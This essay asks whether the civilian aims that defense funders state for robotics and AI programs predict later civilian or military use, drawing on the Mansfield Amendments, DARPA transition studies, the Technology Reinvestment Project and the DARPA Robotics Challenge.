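# Do the stated civilian aims of defense-funded robotics and AI research predict how the technology is used?

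## What is a stated civilian aim in defense research?

Defense ministries fund a lot of research in robotics and artificial intelligence (AI), and they often justify it by its benefits to civilians, such as faster rescue after an earthquake or translation for languages that commercial software neglects. For example, a ministry might pay university teams to build a robot that can cross rubble, open a door and shut a valve, and announce that such robots will help after disasters. The US Department of Defense ran a contest like this, the DARPA Robotics Challenge, from 2012 to 2015. Ten years after such an announcement, a fire brigade or an infantry unit may be using robots developed from the original, or there may be no such robots. The question is whether the announcement would have helped an outsider predict the outcome.

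A stated civilian aim is a benefit to people outside the armed forces that a funder gives as a reason for a program in its own launch documents. It need not be the only or main reason. Aims stated later don't count, because anyone who already knows how a technology was used can choose an aim to match. Aims stated only by researchers don't count either, because researchers usually have their own hopes for the work.

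### How DARPA works

Many of the best-known programs with civilian aims come from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense. The Eisenhower administration founded it in February 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It was originally called ARPA, and older documents use that name. DARPA's budget for fiscal year 2026 is about $4.3 billion, and nearly a hundred program managers oversee some 250 programs.

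A program here is an effort with a set goal, budget and end date, usually three to five years away. The program manager, typically a scientist or engineer who joins the agency for a few years, proposes the goal and then looks for performers, the universities, companies or laboratories paid to do the research. Performers apply by answering a call for proposals, which DARPA often issues as a "broad agency announcement". The call describes a technical problem, what a solution must achieve and why the problem matters. Any civilian aim belongs in the explanation of why the problem matters.

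Transition is the handover of a program's result to an organization that will develop, buy or use it. Deployment is an organization's regular use of the result for its own work. Many results are handed over but never deployed. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001) describes three routes by which DARPA's results reached the armed forces in the 1990s. About 60 percent went directly to the purchasing arm of a military service, which paid to build them into its equipment. In about 30 percent of cases, a company spent its own money on the product and then sold it to the service. The remaining 10 percent or so passed through a service's own research laboratories.

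The company route matters most for civilian aims. A firm that has put its own money into a product has good reason to look for customers outside the armed forces as well, and Richardson favored this route for dual-use products, meaning those that can serve both military and civilian purposes. Richardson wrote under a contract from DARPA and set out to count transitions to the military, so the percentages leave out any result that went only to hospitals or a civilian agency. They therefore don't show how often DARPA's work reaches users outside the military.

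Richardson also found that the rapid turnover of program managers makes transition harder. The person who wrote down a civilian aim has often left the agency by the time anyone can act on it. Under the U.S. Code, DARPA's director still has a general duty to run science and technology programs in a way that fosters their transition to "higher levels of research, development, test, and evaluation". This duty applies to both civilian and military technology, including rescue robots and missiles.

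### Basic, applied and advanced research

The Department of Defense sorts its research and development money into eight categories, roughly by how close the work is to finished equipment. Category 6.1 is basic research, which studies a phenomenon without a product in mind. Category 6.2, applied research, covers work toward meeting a recognized need, and 6.3, advanced technology development, funds components and prototypes for testing under realistic conditions. These three make up what the department calls science and technology, and DARPA has run programs in all of them. The higher categories fund developing, testing and upgrading the systems that the services buy.

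The early categories, basic and applied research, receive a small share of the Pentagon's research and development money. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) cites Congressional Research Service figures from 2022 in which the department accounted for 41.2 percent of all federal research and development money. Basic and applied research together received less than a tenth of the department's portion. Basic research received about a third as much as applied, so it made up at most about 2.5 percent of the department's research and development spending.

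A "basic research" label does not amount to a civilian aim. It describes only how far the work is from a product, though some researchers treat it as a moral dividing line when they decide whose money to take. Widder and colleagues collected 7,187 documents from the department's calls for proposals between 2007 and 2023 and read a selection closely. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, a basic research program, invites "blue sky" work with no application in mind but also requires a link to long-term national security needs. In a call addressed to historically Black colleges, the Army Research Office suggested that basic work on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could support the targeting of field artillery. The three researchers selected these examples and make no claim about how common such wording is.

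### The Mansfield Amendments

ARPA's founding statute of 1958, which Richardson quotes, referred to projects that "pertain to weapon systems and military requirements", but it let the Secretary of Defense decide which projects those were. In 1969 Congress tried to impose a much stricter requirement that defense research have a military purpose.

Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, wrote the new rule because he objected to the Pentagon's funding of academic research. Physics Today reported in February 1970 that Mansfield had pointed out that the Pentagon's request included $311 million for basic academic research, compared with $277 million for the National Science Foundation, the civilian agency created to fund such work. Section 203 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1970 barred the department from paying for any research project without "a direct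 and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

The Pentagon ordered a review of every active project, with a written statement of each one's military relevance. Mansfield then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine how the review was done. According to GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970), officials reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects, and the Army, Navy and Air Force disqualified 434 of them, or 6.5 percent. Only 220 of the disqualified projects involved fiscal year 1970 money, which totaled $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of the basic research budget.

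In 1970, an obvious civilian benefit could count against a defense research project. Reviewers mostly disqualified work that was too remote from any application or that dealt with a problem the military shared with everyone else. The Navy gave up a 14-year study of diet and tooth decay, partly because most sailors do not stay in the Navy for long. The Air Force dropped a project on a better rabies vaccine because rabies was "not a unique military problem". It also dropped a study of migrating swans that might have helped both military and civilian pilots avoid collisions.

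ARPA judged all 403 of its research projects relevant, including a plan to spend nearly $9.6 million on computer tools for behavioral scientists, which GAO thought might fit better at the National Science Foundation. The auditors attributed such differences to a lack of common standards, because the Pentagon had never defined "direct and apparent". Officials told them that nearly any project could pass as relevant "by use of the proper phrases". The Navy's instructions even included a category for projects whose title or statement of objectives failed the test but could be rewritten to comply. Such a rewrite changed the project's official purpose without changing the research, which is a good reason to be wary of any purpose that a funder writes down to satisfy a rule.

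The strict rule applied only to funds for fiscal year 1970, which ended in June 1970, and the House of Representatives had voted in May to drop it for the following year. Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) reported that the department went beyond the rule and stopped some projects that still had money from earlier years. But Grant Hansen, the Air Force's assistant secretary for research, told the magazine that budget problems caused the cuts and that the service had used section 203 mainly to choose what to cut. Part of the damage that scientists blamed on Mansfield would therefore probably have happened anyway.

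In October 1970 Congress replaced that test with a weaker one. Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", and only "in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense". The relationship no longer had to be direct or apparent, the function no longer had to be specific, and the decision now belonged to the Secretary, whose own department wanted to spend the money. Unlike the earlier rule, this one had no end date, since it covered funds under "this or any other Act". The next section of the law partly addressed Mansfield's original complaint by declaring that the National Science Foundation should provide a larger share of support for basic science.

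Histories of computing often mention a second Mansfield Amendment, of 1973, which limited ARPA's money to projects with direct military application. They attribute to it a sharp drop in ARPA's support for university computer science and the departure of researchers to private laboratories such as Xerox PARC. It is hard to establish how long the amendment bound ARPA. The notes to the research statute in the U.S. Code's *Research and Engineering Generally* trace the general relevance rule back to 1970 but list no act of 1973. The amendment may have been a condition on a single year's appropriation, which would explain its absence from the notes because it would have lapsed with the money. In 1988, Congress wrote the milder 1970 wording into the permanent statute.

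ARPA's director told a House committee that the agency's new leadership had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 and had steered the portfolio toward defense before the Mansfield Amendment (section 203) existed. By this account, the amendment mainly added paperwork. From January 1970, every request for a new or extended project had to include a section on its relevance to the agency's mission. The director had an interest in presenting ARPA to the committee as suitably military, but the account is consistent with GAO's count, in which no ARPA project was disqualified.

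### What the law allows today

Congress loosened the test again in 1993. Under section 4001 of the U.S. Code, the department may now pay for research that either relates to "weapon systems and other military needs" or is "of potential interest to the Department of Defense". A separate clause forbids spending on any project unless the Secretary considers it to be of potential interest. The Secretary can delegate that judgment.

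Under this section, a defense agency may fund work that has no military purpose in the ordinary sense. It does not have to name a weapon or a military function, and it can give a civilian benefit as its reason. But the department must have some conceivable interest in the work. This requirement is easy to meet. The rabies vaccine that failed to qualify in 1970 would surely qualify now, because soldiers serve in places where dogs carry rabies.

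For every program with a civilian aim, somebody in the department must therefore have been able to regard the work as potentially interesting for defense, whether or not that interest appears in the public documents. So if the military later uses the results of a program whose stated aim was disaster relief, that use alone doesn't prove a broken promise or a hidden plan.

### Three kinds of civilian aim

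Civilian aims differ in how much room they leave for the armed forces.

- **A benefit for civilians alone.** The funder names users who are not soldiers and a task that armies do not normally perform, such as a search tool that helps prosecutors find victims of human trafficking.
- **A shared mission.** Civilian bodies and armed forces both carry out the task, as with a robot that enters a collapsed building, which a fire brigade and an army engineer unit could each use.
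- **A hoped-for commercial product.** The funder expects companies to sell the result on the open market, for example a cheap sensor that carmakers would buy in large numbers.

If the stated aim is to benefit only civilians, a later military deployment clearly departs from it. If the aim is a mission that civilians and the military share, such as digging people out of rubble, military use may be consistent with it. A commercial aim is the loosest because it names a market but not the buyers. The legal definition of dual-use products gives little help here because it concerns capability. The U.S. Code (2010) defined them as those "capable of meeting requirements for military and nonmilitary applications", so a product can qualify without having any civilian customers.

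### Where funders state their aims

A program's aims appear in four kinds of document, each written for different readers. The budget request is for Congress, where members of the defense committees want to know what the armed forces will get for the money. The call for proposals is for researchers, who need the technical goals and may care about what they are contributing to. The press release is for journalists and the public, so it tends to begin with something a lay reader can picture. The web page of the organization doing the research is for students, colleagues and possible customers.

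The documents also differ in scope and date. A single budget entry can cover several programs, and the department drafts it long before the money arrives, while a performer may describe only its own piece of a program, years after the launch. For one and the same rescue robot, the budget request might speak of machines that spare troops from danger, the call of disaster response, and a laboratory's page of helping old people at home. None of these has to be false. (Why agencies choose to stress civilian benefits at all is a separate matter.)

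Performers' descriptions of their own research need particular caution. Widder and colleagues give the example of Carnegie Mellon University, which draws 42 percent of its research funding from the Department of Defense. In debating the ethics of this money, its School of Computer Science has distinguished weapons research from all other research. Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, counted as "non-weapons" research because the university itself had mounted no weapons on it. The law does little to correct such descriptions. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure requirements for recipients of research and development funds* oblige performers, with some exceptions, to state in public documents how many dollars they received from the department for the work, but not the purpose of the funding.

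A program therefore has a stated civilian aim only if the funder stated that aim in a document written at the launch, such as a budget request, a call for proposals or a press release. An aim that appears only on a performer's page does not count. If the funder's documents give different aims, the program has more than one stated aim.

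## How can one test whether a stated aim predicts a use?

A stated civilian aim could predict that civilians are more likely to use the technology, that the armed forces are less likely to use it, or both. A test needs to count civilian and military use separately, because many technologies, such as the internet, have both kinds of user, and a program that achieves its civilian aim may also equip an army.

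Each count also needs a comparison group of programs whose funders named only military aims at launch. If 60 percent of programs with stated civilian aims reached civilian use, and 60 percent of the comparison group did too, the stated aim would not have helped an outsider predict civilian use.

### An invented example

A test could start with 20 programs, ten with a stated civilian aim and ten with only military aims. Years later, someone would check which of them led to regular use by civilians. The numbers here are invented.

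| Stated aim | Reached civilian use | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Military only | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| All programs | 11 | 9 | 20 |

The base rate is how often an outcome occurs across all programs, whatever their stated aim. Here, 11 of the 20 programs had a civilian use, so someone who knew only that a program was one of these 20 should put its chance of civilian use at 55 percent.

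The likelihood ratio tells this person how far to move from the base rate after learning the aim. It is how much more often a sign appears when an outcome occurs than when it does not. The sign here is a stated civilian aim, which 6 of the 11 programs that reached civilian use had, and 4 of the 9 that did not:

(6/11) ÷ (4/9) = 0.545 ÷ 0.444 ≈ 1.23

If the ratio were 1, knowing the aim would not change the estimate. The base rate corresponds to odds of 11 to 9, or about 1.22. Multiplying these by the ratio of 1.23 gives odds of 1.5, which is a probability of 0.6. The top row shows the same result directly, since 6 of its 10 programs succeeded, but the longer calculation separates the five percentage points that the aim adds from the base rate. If nine of the ten civilian programs had succeeded and only three of the others, the likelihood ratio would be 6, and learning the aim would raise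 the estimate from 60 to 90 percent.

The same 20 programs need a second table for military use.

| Stated aim | Reached military use | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Military only | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| All programs | 15 | 5 | 20 |

The base rate is now 0.75, and the likelihood ratio is (7/15) ÷ (3/5), or about 0.78. Because the ratio is below 1, a civilian aim lowers the estimate, but only from 75 to 70 percent. A researcher who chose one of the civilian programs to keep the work out of military hands would fail seven times in ten. The two tables record 26 uses among 20 programs, so at least six programs reached both kinds of user.

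Gaps this small could easily be luck. If one assigned the eleven civilian successes at random among the 20 programs, the civilian group would get six or more half of the time. A split of nine to three would favor the civilian group by chance only about one time in a hundred. The base rate and the likelihood ratio also depend on how many programs of each kind one collects. With 100 military programs instead of ten, and the same success rate of one half, the likelihood ratio for civilian use would rise to 1.45, although the aim would predict no better than before. It is safest to compare the plain rates, six in ten and five in ten.

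Neither table shows that a stated aim causes a use. A funder may mention disaster relief because fire brigades were already asking for such a robot. The aim would then predict the use without causing it, which is enough for an outsider who only wants to predict the outcome.

### Rules for coding the cases

Real programs are harder to sort, so a fair comparison needs the same four facts about each one.

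The first thing to record is each program's stated aim at launch. A program with any stated civilian aim belongs in the civilian row, even if its funder also named military ones. A note should record whether the civilian aim was a benefit for civilians alone, a shared mission or a hoped-for commercial product. If the funder rewrites the aim after the launch, the program stays in its original row.

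The outcome is classified as no use, civilian use, military use or both. Only deployment counts as use, not demonstrations, field trials or purchases for evaluation. Companies, hospitals, fire brigades, police forces and private customers count as civilian users. The armed forces of any country and intelligence agencies count as military users. Including intelligence agencies is debatable, but a linguist who objects to military use of translation software would probably also object to a spy agency using it.

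Lineage is the documented path from a program to a later product. It is strong if the product contains the program's own hardware, code or data. It is weaker if the same company built something new, and weakest if the only connection is people who moved on to other work. Results that depend on the weakest kind of lineage should be treated with little confidence.

The date of the last check matters because, within five years, an unused technology may find users and a product now in use may become obsolete.

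### What can distort the count

Anyone who starts from well-known technologies and works back to the programs behind them will find only successes, because people forget the rest. Richardson and two colleagues at the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a research organization in Virginia, ran into this problem when they listed 124 DARPA products that the armed forces had adopted over forty years. They could not calculate a success rate because they did not know how many programs DARPA had run in that time.

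Secrecy hides some military uses. The same team estimated from interviews with former DARPA employees that one classified product had reached the armed forces about every two years, or roughly 20 in all, and left these off the list. Failing to find a military user is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than failing to find a civilian user, since companies and relief organizations usually have reason to publicize what they use.

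Richardson's team found that a technology typically took five to twenty years to get from the start of a DARPA program into a fielded system. An outcome of "none" for a program that began in 2018 may therefore mean only that its technology has not been used yet.

Loose lineage has the opposite effect, because it can connect almost any program to almost any use. The Potomac list of military products includes whole companies, such as the computer maker Sun Microsystems, which had $950 million of defense business in 1996. By that standard, most computing research of the period had a military use. Strong lineage can also lead to unexpected uses. Under a DARPA contract, engineers designed a rocket belt for the Army. The Army never fielded it, but the belt's small, efficient engine later powered the Tomahawk cruise missile.

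These distortions matter most when they affect one group more than the other. If secrecy hid a tenth of the military uses in both groups, both rates would be too low, but comparing them would still be valid. If secrecy mostly hid the results of programs with openly military aims, the gap between the groups would look smaller than it is.

### Eighteen programs from 1991

One way to counter selective memory is to follow every program that began in a single year, successful or not. Richardson's team did this for DARPA's fiscal year 1991, which was long enough ago for results to appear and recent enough for people to remember the work. The team identified 18 new programs from directors' statements, calls for proposals and a budget printout covering 1989 to 1992, and interviewed many of the managers and contractors.

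The team counted a program as a success if a military service had spent money to put the program's product into a military system. In some cases it also counted programs whose product a service had adopted into a large development program that had not yet delivered equipment. By this standard, 12 of the 18 programs (67 percent) had succeeded by 2001, while the team had expected about 25 percent.

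Nine of the 18 programs belonged to two types that probably made success easier. Five were insertion programs, which were meant to get a technology into military equipment quickly, and four were consortia, in which companies or universities shared the costs with the government. Seven of these nine transitioned, compared with five (56 percent) of the other nine. All of these rates are rough. With 12 successes in 18 programs, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 84 percent.

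Another possible explanation, according to Richardson, is that the team had looked harder at 1991 than at any other year. Only half of the transitions from the 1991 programs were on the team's earlier list of 1990s products. If 1991 was typical, such lists miss about half of DARPA's military successes, though Richardson called this conjecture. The conjecture is plausible because DARPA kept poor records of its results, a weakness that GAO still found in 2015.

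Neither question can be answered from these figures, because the team counted only military transitions and did not code the aims. The computing programs among the 18 show how much these omissions matter.

| Program | Purpose | Result by 2001 | Counted as a success? | Outcome by the rules above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning initiative with the Air Force | Software to plan and schedule military operations | Several planning tools in regular use at US commands | Yes | Military |
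| High-performance networking | Faster networks for defense, built on commercial technology | Technology in wide commercial use, which the military also buys | Yes | Both |
| HiPer-D | Running a warship's weapons system on networked commercial computers | Design adopted for the next version of the Navy's Aegis system | Yes | None yet |
| SPEAKeasy | One programmable radio to replace several | Navy buying radios that use the technology | Yes | Military; civilian only by loose lineage |
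| Memory chip consortium | Advanced memory chips for defense and commercial buyers | Commercial product, probably obsolete by 2001 | No | Civilian |

The memory chip program achieved half of what it set out to do. Micron Technology developed the chips and sold them commercially. The program manager considered the work a success, but Richardson's team had to record a failure because no military service had adopted the chips. By contrast, the team counted HiPer-D as a success before any ship had sailed with the new system.

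The planning initiative is the clearest example of AI research in the group, and it shows that even a celebrated result with a known user can be hard to assign to one program. The US Transportation Command used the initiative's Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) to plan troop movements in the first weeks of Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 war against Iraq. According to Richardson, planners got tanks and heavy artillery from Europe to Saudi Arabia at least three weeks sooner than they could have without it. A Commerce Department study credited the $4 million tool with saving more during the war than the US government had invested in AI research up to then. However, the war began in January 1991 and the initiative formally began in February, so much of the work on DART must have come before the program that gets the credit.

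The team left out one 1991 program, on technology against illegal drugs. Richardson explained that it was not typical of DARPA, because its subject belonged more to the National Institute of Justice, and that it moved to the Justice Department within two years. Leaving it out was reasonable for counting military transitions, but it makes the count less useful for testing civilian aims, because this was the program that most obviously went to a civilian agency.

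The study offers weak evidence that civilian and military success can go together. The team rated each product's military impact on a three-level scale. Four of the 12 successes reached the armed forces through companies that had invested their own money, and all four received the middle rating. The other eight received the lowest. One of the four produced a small laser that became a standard part of fast internet connections and also went into Navy fighter aircraft. Another produced the tiny mirrors inside most projectors of the time, which the Air Force adopted for aircraft displays. The ratings were the team's own judgment and the numbers are very small, but they don't support the idea that a civilian market keeps a technology away from the military.

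### The Technology Reinvestment Project

Richardson's team knew both the number of starts and the number of successes for one other group, the Technology Reinvestment Project (TRP), which had openly civilian aims. DARPA managed the TRP from 1993 to 1997, when defense budgets were shrinking after the Cold War. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) described the project's purpose as making weapons more affordable while also helping American industry compete. According to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Dual Use Research Project Report* (1996), $846 million went to developing technology, and smaller sums went to spreading it and training engineers.

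The law behind the Technology Reinvestment Project included civilian aims from the beginning. *Technology Reinvestment Project* (Cooper, 1995), GAO testimony to a Senate subcommittee, lists the aims Congress set, which included military supply, growth in high-wage industries, retraining for displaced workers and help for small businesses. Applicants in 1993 had to show that the market would sustain their technology within five years without further federal money. The project is a clear case of research intended to produce a commercial product, although it also had military aims.

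Cooper's team examined 11 randomly chosen projects and found that six addressed a specific military need, while five would help the military only indirectly, for example by keeping a supplier in business. One of the five was a plan to adapt explosive devices from space and weapons work into tools for freeing people from crashed cars and collapsed buildings. The company, Hi-Shear Technology, worked with a California fire department and was soon selling two metal cutters. But it had dropped the explosive technology from one of its tools, which reduced the benefit to the defense industry, and DARPA cut the project's funding by $254,000.

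Congress soon pushed TRP toward military needs. In 1994 it required the armed services to participate fully in choosing topics and evaluating proposals. In 1995 it withheld that year's money until the Pentagon certified that service representatives held a majority on the selection panels and reported which military need each new project addressed. DARPA dropped the training and technology-spreading projects and cut the number of topics from 13 to 8. Anyone who coded TRP's aims from its 1995 documents would find a much more military program than the one Congress had founded. Two earlier dual-use programs, one on fast integrated circuits and the other the Strategic Computing Program, had also gravitated toward dedicated military production, according to *The Dual-Use Dilemma* in Issues in Science and Technology.

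The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies later reviewed 112 of TRP's 133 technology development projects. According to a summary by SSTI, an organization that follows technology policy in the US states, a third of the projects had already led to commercial products, and the reviewers expected another 61 percent to do so soon. The figure for military transition was also 33 percent, which Richardson later described as a projection. The expectations deserve some skepticism because DARPA paid for the review, and the institute had admitted in its 1996 report that most TRP products were too immature to judge and that it had to "substitute extrapolation for hard data".

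Whether 33 percent is high or low depends on the comparison group. The TRP review compared it with an estimate of 18 percent for traditional military research, so the dual-use projects seemed almost twice as likely to reach the armed forces. They seem half as likely when compared with the 67 percent for DARPA's 1991 programs. The two comparisons therefore suggest opposite conclusions about whether a civilian aim goes with more or less military use.

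I would trust neither.

Both comparisons are flawed because the TRP review counted single projects, while the 1991 study counted whole programs and treated a program as a success if any part of it succeeded. One of the 1991 successes, an effort to put ceramic parts into military equipment, included 14 projects. Three had reached the field by 2001, so its success rate would have been 21 percent if counted by project. The 1991 group also included several programs with commercial aims of their own, such as the memory chip consortium, so it was not a purely military comparison group.

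How programs define a transition can change the rate just as much. GAO reviewed Pentagon programs meant to speed fairly mature technology to its users, which reported that over 70 percent of their projects had transitioned. About a quarter of those projects had gone to other organizations, such as test centers, rather than to a purchasing program or to troops. TRP has no comparison group for civilian use, because nobody counted how many of the 1991 programs reached civilians.

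## Did the robots of the DARPA Robotics Challenge go to disasters?

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, which ran from 2012 to 2015, was a contest for robots that could work in places too dangerous for people. It is easier to judge than the Technology Reinvestment Project because DARPA published its aim, its tasks and the teams' scores. More than eleven years after the finals, neither DARPA's pages nor press reports on the best-known contest robots and their successors describe one in regular use at real disasters. Some of the teams have since built better robots, and one of these won a US Army prize in September 2026.

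### The stated aim

According to the first sentence of DARPA's official program page, *Innovation in Human-supervised Robotic Technology*, the Pentagon's strategic plan called for the Joint Force, the US military services acting together, "to conduct humanitarian, disaster relief, and related operations". Some disasters are too large or too dangerous for rescuers to respond in time, so DARPA wanted teams to develop robots that could do the dangerous work while people supervised them from a distance.

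The contest also had its own website for teams and spectators. On it, DARPA stated the same aim, robots that help people respond to natural and man-made disasters, but left out the sentence about the Joint Force. A student who joined a team after reading only this site could easily have missed the military connection.

DARPA announced the contest in April 2012, and the surviving copies of these pages date from October 2014 or later. A strict coder would want the original announcement, which DARPA seems to have taken down, according to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*. But the tasks DARPA announced in 2012 already included closing a valve and reconnecting a hose, so disaster relief was probably the aim from the beginning.

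The idea for the contest came from the nuclear accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi power plant, which began when an earthquake and tsunami struck on March 11, 2011. In *Robot to the rescue*, Gill Pratt (2013), who managed the contest at DARPA, described how workers entered the dark reactor buildings the next day to vent hydrogen by hand. They soon reached their radiation limits and had to turn back. The hydrogen built up in three buildings and fueled explosions that badly damaged the plant.

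American companies sent robots, including models they had developed for military scouting, but the plant's staff needed weeks of training to operate them. By then, the robots could do little more than survey the damage and measure radiation. Defense One (2014) reported that four robots donated by iRobot sent back video from inside the plant but could do none of the work needed to slow the meltdown. Others got stuck in rubble or could not open doors.

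Pratt and other DARPA officials thought that better robots might have made a difference in the first days of the Fukushima disaster. They consulted firefighters and other disaster experts and chose tasks that would have been useful there. The stated aim therefore shaped the contest, which is some evidence that the aim was sincere. Japan's ministry of economy, trade and industry also signed an agreement with the Pentagon to work together on disaster robots.

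### What Pratt said about military use

In his 2013 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for which DARPA paid the research costs, Pratt stated that the contest would not develop lethal or fully autonomous systems. But he added that some of its technology "may eventually be used in such systems", and pointed out that the same was true of civilian robots for factories or for the care of old people. He also argued that the contest's methods of remote supervision were closer to what surgical robots need than to what military drones do.

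Pratt said DARPA had tried hard to be honest about this with teams that were uneasy about taking defense money. Public statements were sometimes simpler. For example, just before the finals, Pratt told the US radio network NPR that the competition was about disaster relief and not war (Michigan Public, *The Pentagon Wants These Robots To Save The Day*, 2015).

In a Guardian interview a week after the finals, *Man behind Darpa's robotics challenge* (Thielman, 2015), a journalist asked Pratt how DARPA had decided which kind of science to advance, given that people could use it for good or ill. Pratt answered that progress in robotics "can apply to all areas" and gave military supply as an example. He said that supporting one American soldier overseas cost between $750,000 and $1 million, mostly because it is hard to move supplies through dangerous places. The technology in disaster robots could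 also be used in robots for such dull work.

These statements are consistent with one another, but an outsider could predict little about the outcome from them. In the 2013 article, Pratt named disaster relief, health care, farming, industry and defense as possible uses, so a close reader would have considered all five possible.

### The trials of December 2013

DARPA split the contest into three events. The first, in June 2013, was a computer simulation in which teams made a virtual robot drive, cross rough ground and handle a fire hose. More than 100 teams and individuals signed up. Members of the ten best formed seven teams, and each team got a real robot called Atlas, which Boston Dynamics had built with DARPA's money. DARPA also funded seven teams to build their own robots, including two from NASA and one from the weapons maker Raytheon, which did not get past the design reviews.

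The US Department of Commerce classed the Atlas robot as a munition, despite the contest's humanitarian aim. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) does not allow munitions on its campus. According to Communications of the ACM's *Robots Compete in Disaster Scenarios*, MIT's team could not accept its Atlas until August 2013, after arranging for the robot to count as a "sensitive device" instead. This left the team four months to practice.

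On December 20 and 21, 2013, 16 teams brought their robots to a motor-racing track in Homestead, Florida, for the trials. Each team had up to 30 minutes for each of eight tasks and could score up to 32 points in total. The organizers slowed and limited communication between the robots and their operators because networks often fail in disasters. The robots had power cables, and safety lines caught them when they fell.

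Schaft, a young Japanese company whose founders came from the University of Tokyo, won with 27 points. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), a nonprofit that used an Atlas, came second with 20. Carnegie Mellon University followed with 18 and MIT with 16. Pratt had said beforehand that he would be thrilled if even one team got half the points, and four did, as DARPA (2013) reported.

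### The finals of June 2015

The finals took place on June 5 and 6, 2015, at a fairground in Pomona, California. Each robot had an hour to complete a course of eight tasks, which Pratt thought a person could finish in about ten minutes. The prizes totaled $3.5 million.

Twenty-three teams competed in the finals, which DARPA described as a dozen American teams and eleven from abroad. The Guardian counted 25 robots, while NPR and Popular Science counted 24. DARPA's list of qualified teams has 25 names, but two of them, Intelligent Pioneer and NEDO-Hydra, do not appear in its final standings.

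Three teams completed all eight tasks and were ranked by time. KAIST, a South Korean university, won $2 million with its robot DRC-Hubo, which took 44 minutes and 28 seconds. IHMC's Atlas robot, Running Man, took about six minutes longer and won $1 million. Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP took 55 minutes and won $500,000. Four other teams completed seven tasks, but nearly half of the field completed three or fewer.

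DARPA's own *Robots Elicit Cheers, Gasps and Groans* (2015) acknowledges that "robot after robot teetered and fell" on the first day, and a reporter asked whether MIT's robot was okay.

### Were the finals too easy?

Popular Science called the contest a failure, mainly because the tasks had become much easier than the ones DARPA first announced. The 2012 plan required a robot to get into a vehicle by itself and, at the end, break through a concrete wall. DARPA had dropped or relaxed some of these requirements by the trials, and it relaxed the tasks further for the finals.

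| Trials, 2013 | Finals, 2015 |
|---|---|
| Drive a utility vehicle and get out | The same, as two separate tasks |
| Open a series of doors | Open one door |
| Find and close leaking valves | Turn one valve |
| Cut through a wall | Cut a small hole in a wall |
| Cross rough ground; clear debris from a doorway | Cross cinder blocks or get past eight pieces of debris |
| Climb an industrial ladder | Climb four stairs |
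| Carry and connect a fire hose | Pull down a large switch (first day) or move a plug to another socket (second day) |

DARPA also relaxed its rule on falling. In June 2014 it announced that people would not be allowed to help a robot that fell or got stuck. But in the finals, team members and officials lifted fallen robots back onto their feet with cables and frames, and a team lost ten minutes each time. CHIMP was the only robot that got up without help.

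The organizers had several answers. They had warned from the start that the rules could change. *DARPA Official* (2014), a post by the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), quotes Pratt calling his early plans for the finals "subject to change". In March 2015, Pratt explained that a time penalty for falling would roughly represent a rescue team with a spare robot. After the finals, he said the contest had gone "extremely well" because three teams had earned every point and one robot had fallen and got back up.

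Popular Science was right about most of the tasks, but the finals were harder than the trials in other ways. The robots had no power cables or safety lines, their communications were worse, and they had one hour for the whole course instead of up to four. DARPA had said before the finals that it expected robots with roughly the competence of a two-year-old child, a modest standard that the best ones arguably reached.

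Neither side claimed that the robots were ready for a fire brigade. A robot that stands still for minutes in front of a closed door and needs several people to lift it when it falls would be of little use in a burning building. Popular Science called for DARPA to hold a second contest, as the agency had done after every driverless car failed in its first desert race in 2004. DARPA later said on the contest's website that it had never planned to continue after the finals.

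Other organizations would therefore have had to turn the prototypes into products. Pratt wrote in 2013 that the contest robots cost up to several million dollars each, and that governments and companies would have to make them much cheaper so that rescuers could buy them before the next disaster. When the Guardian asked him in 2015 how humanoids would reach the private sector, he suggested manufacturing, agriculture and the care of aging populations as possible markets, but not disaster relief. The omission is understandable, because a robot that works only in disasters would rarely be used.

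### What became of the robots

Atlas has come closest to regular use. Google bought Boston Dynamics in 2013, and some people in the armed forces resented this because the government had paid $10 million for eight robots and the new owner would not sell to the Defense Department. Pratt told the Guardian that DARPA did not mind at all. He said that commercial production makes technology much cheaper and that the military can often adopt a specialized version later, giving cellphones as an example. By this reasoning, DARPA could benefit from a purely civilian product even if its maker refused to sell to the military.

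The Atlas used in the contest was a hydraulic research robot. Boston Dynamics has since brought an all-electric version to market, as Mike Oitzman reported in The Robot Report in 2026, and has pledged not to put weapons on its general-purpose robots. In July 2026, Fortune covered an Atlas that had delivered the ball at a World Cup match between Brazil and Norway. Neither that demonstration nor the commercial release proves that customers use the robot in their daily work. The electric Atlas is also a new machine from the same company, so it has the weaker kind of link to the contest.

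Google bought Schaft as well. Schaft won the trials, which entitled it to more DARPA funding, but in March 2014 it chose to fund itself. By June it had left the contest to work on its first commercial product. Its departure freed money for DARPA to fund two more finalists. DARPA's pages have no later information about Schaft and do not link the company to any disaster.

The documented result for KAIST is the prize it won. NASA, which had purposes of its own, entered two robots. The Johnson Space Center built a humanoid called Valkyrie for the trials, where it failed because of a network problem, according to A3, a trade association for automation. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's four-limbed RoboSimian did much better and finished fifth in the finals. NPR reported at the time that NASA might one day use it to explore caves on other planets.

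The contest's software is harder to trace. The virtual round ran on Gazebo, a free robot simulator maintained by the Open Source Robotics Foundation, as described in Robohub's *DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge a practical step forward on the long road* (2013). Anyone can download Gazebo without telling its developers, and it is older than the contest, so it would be difficult to determine which of its users, military or civilian, benefit from the work that DARPA paid for. I have therefore left it out of the coding.

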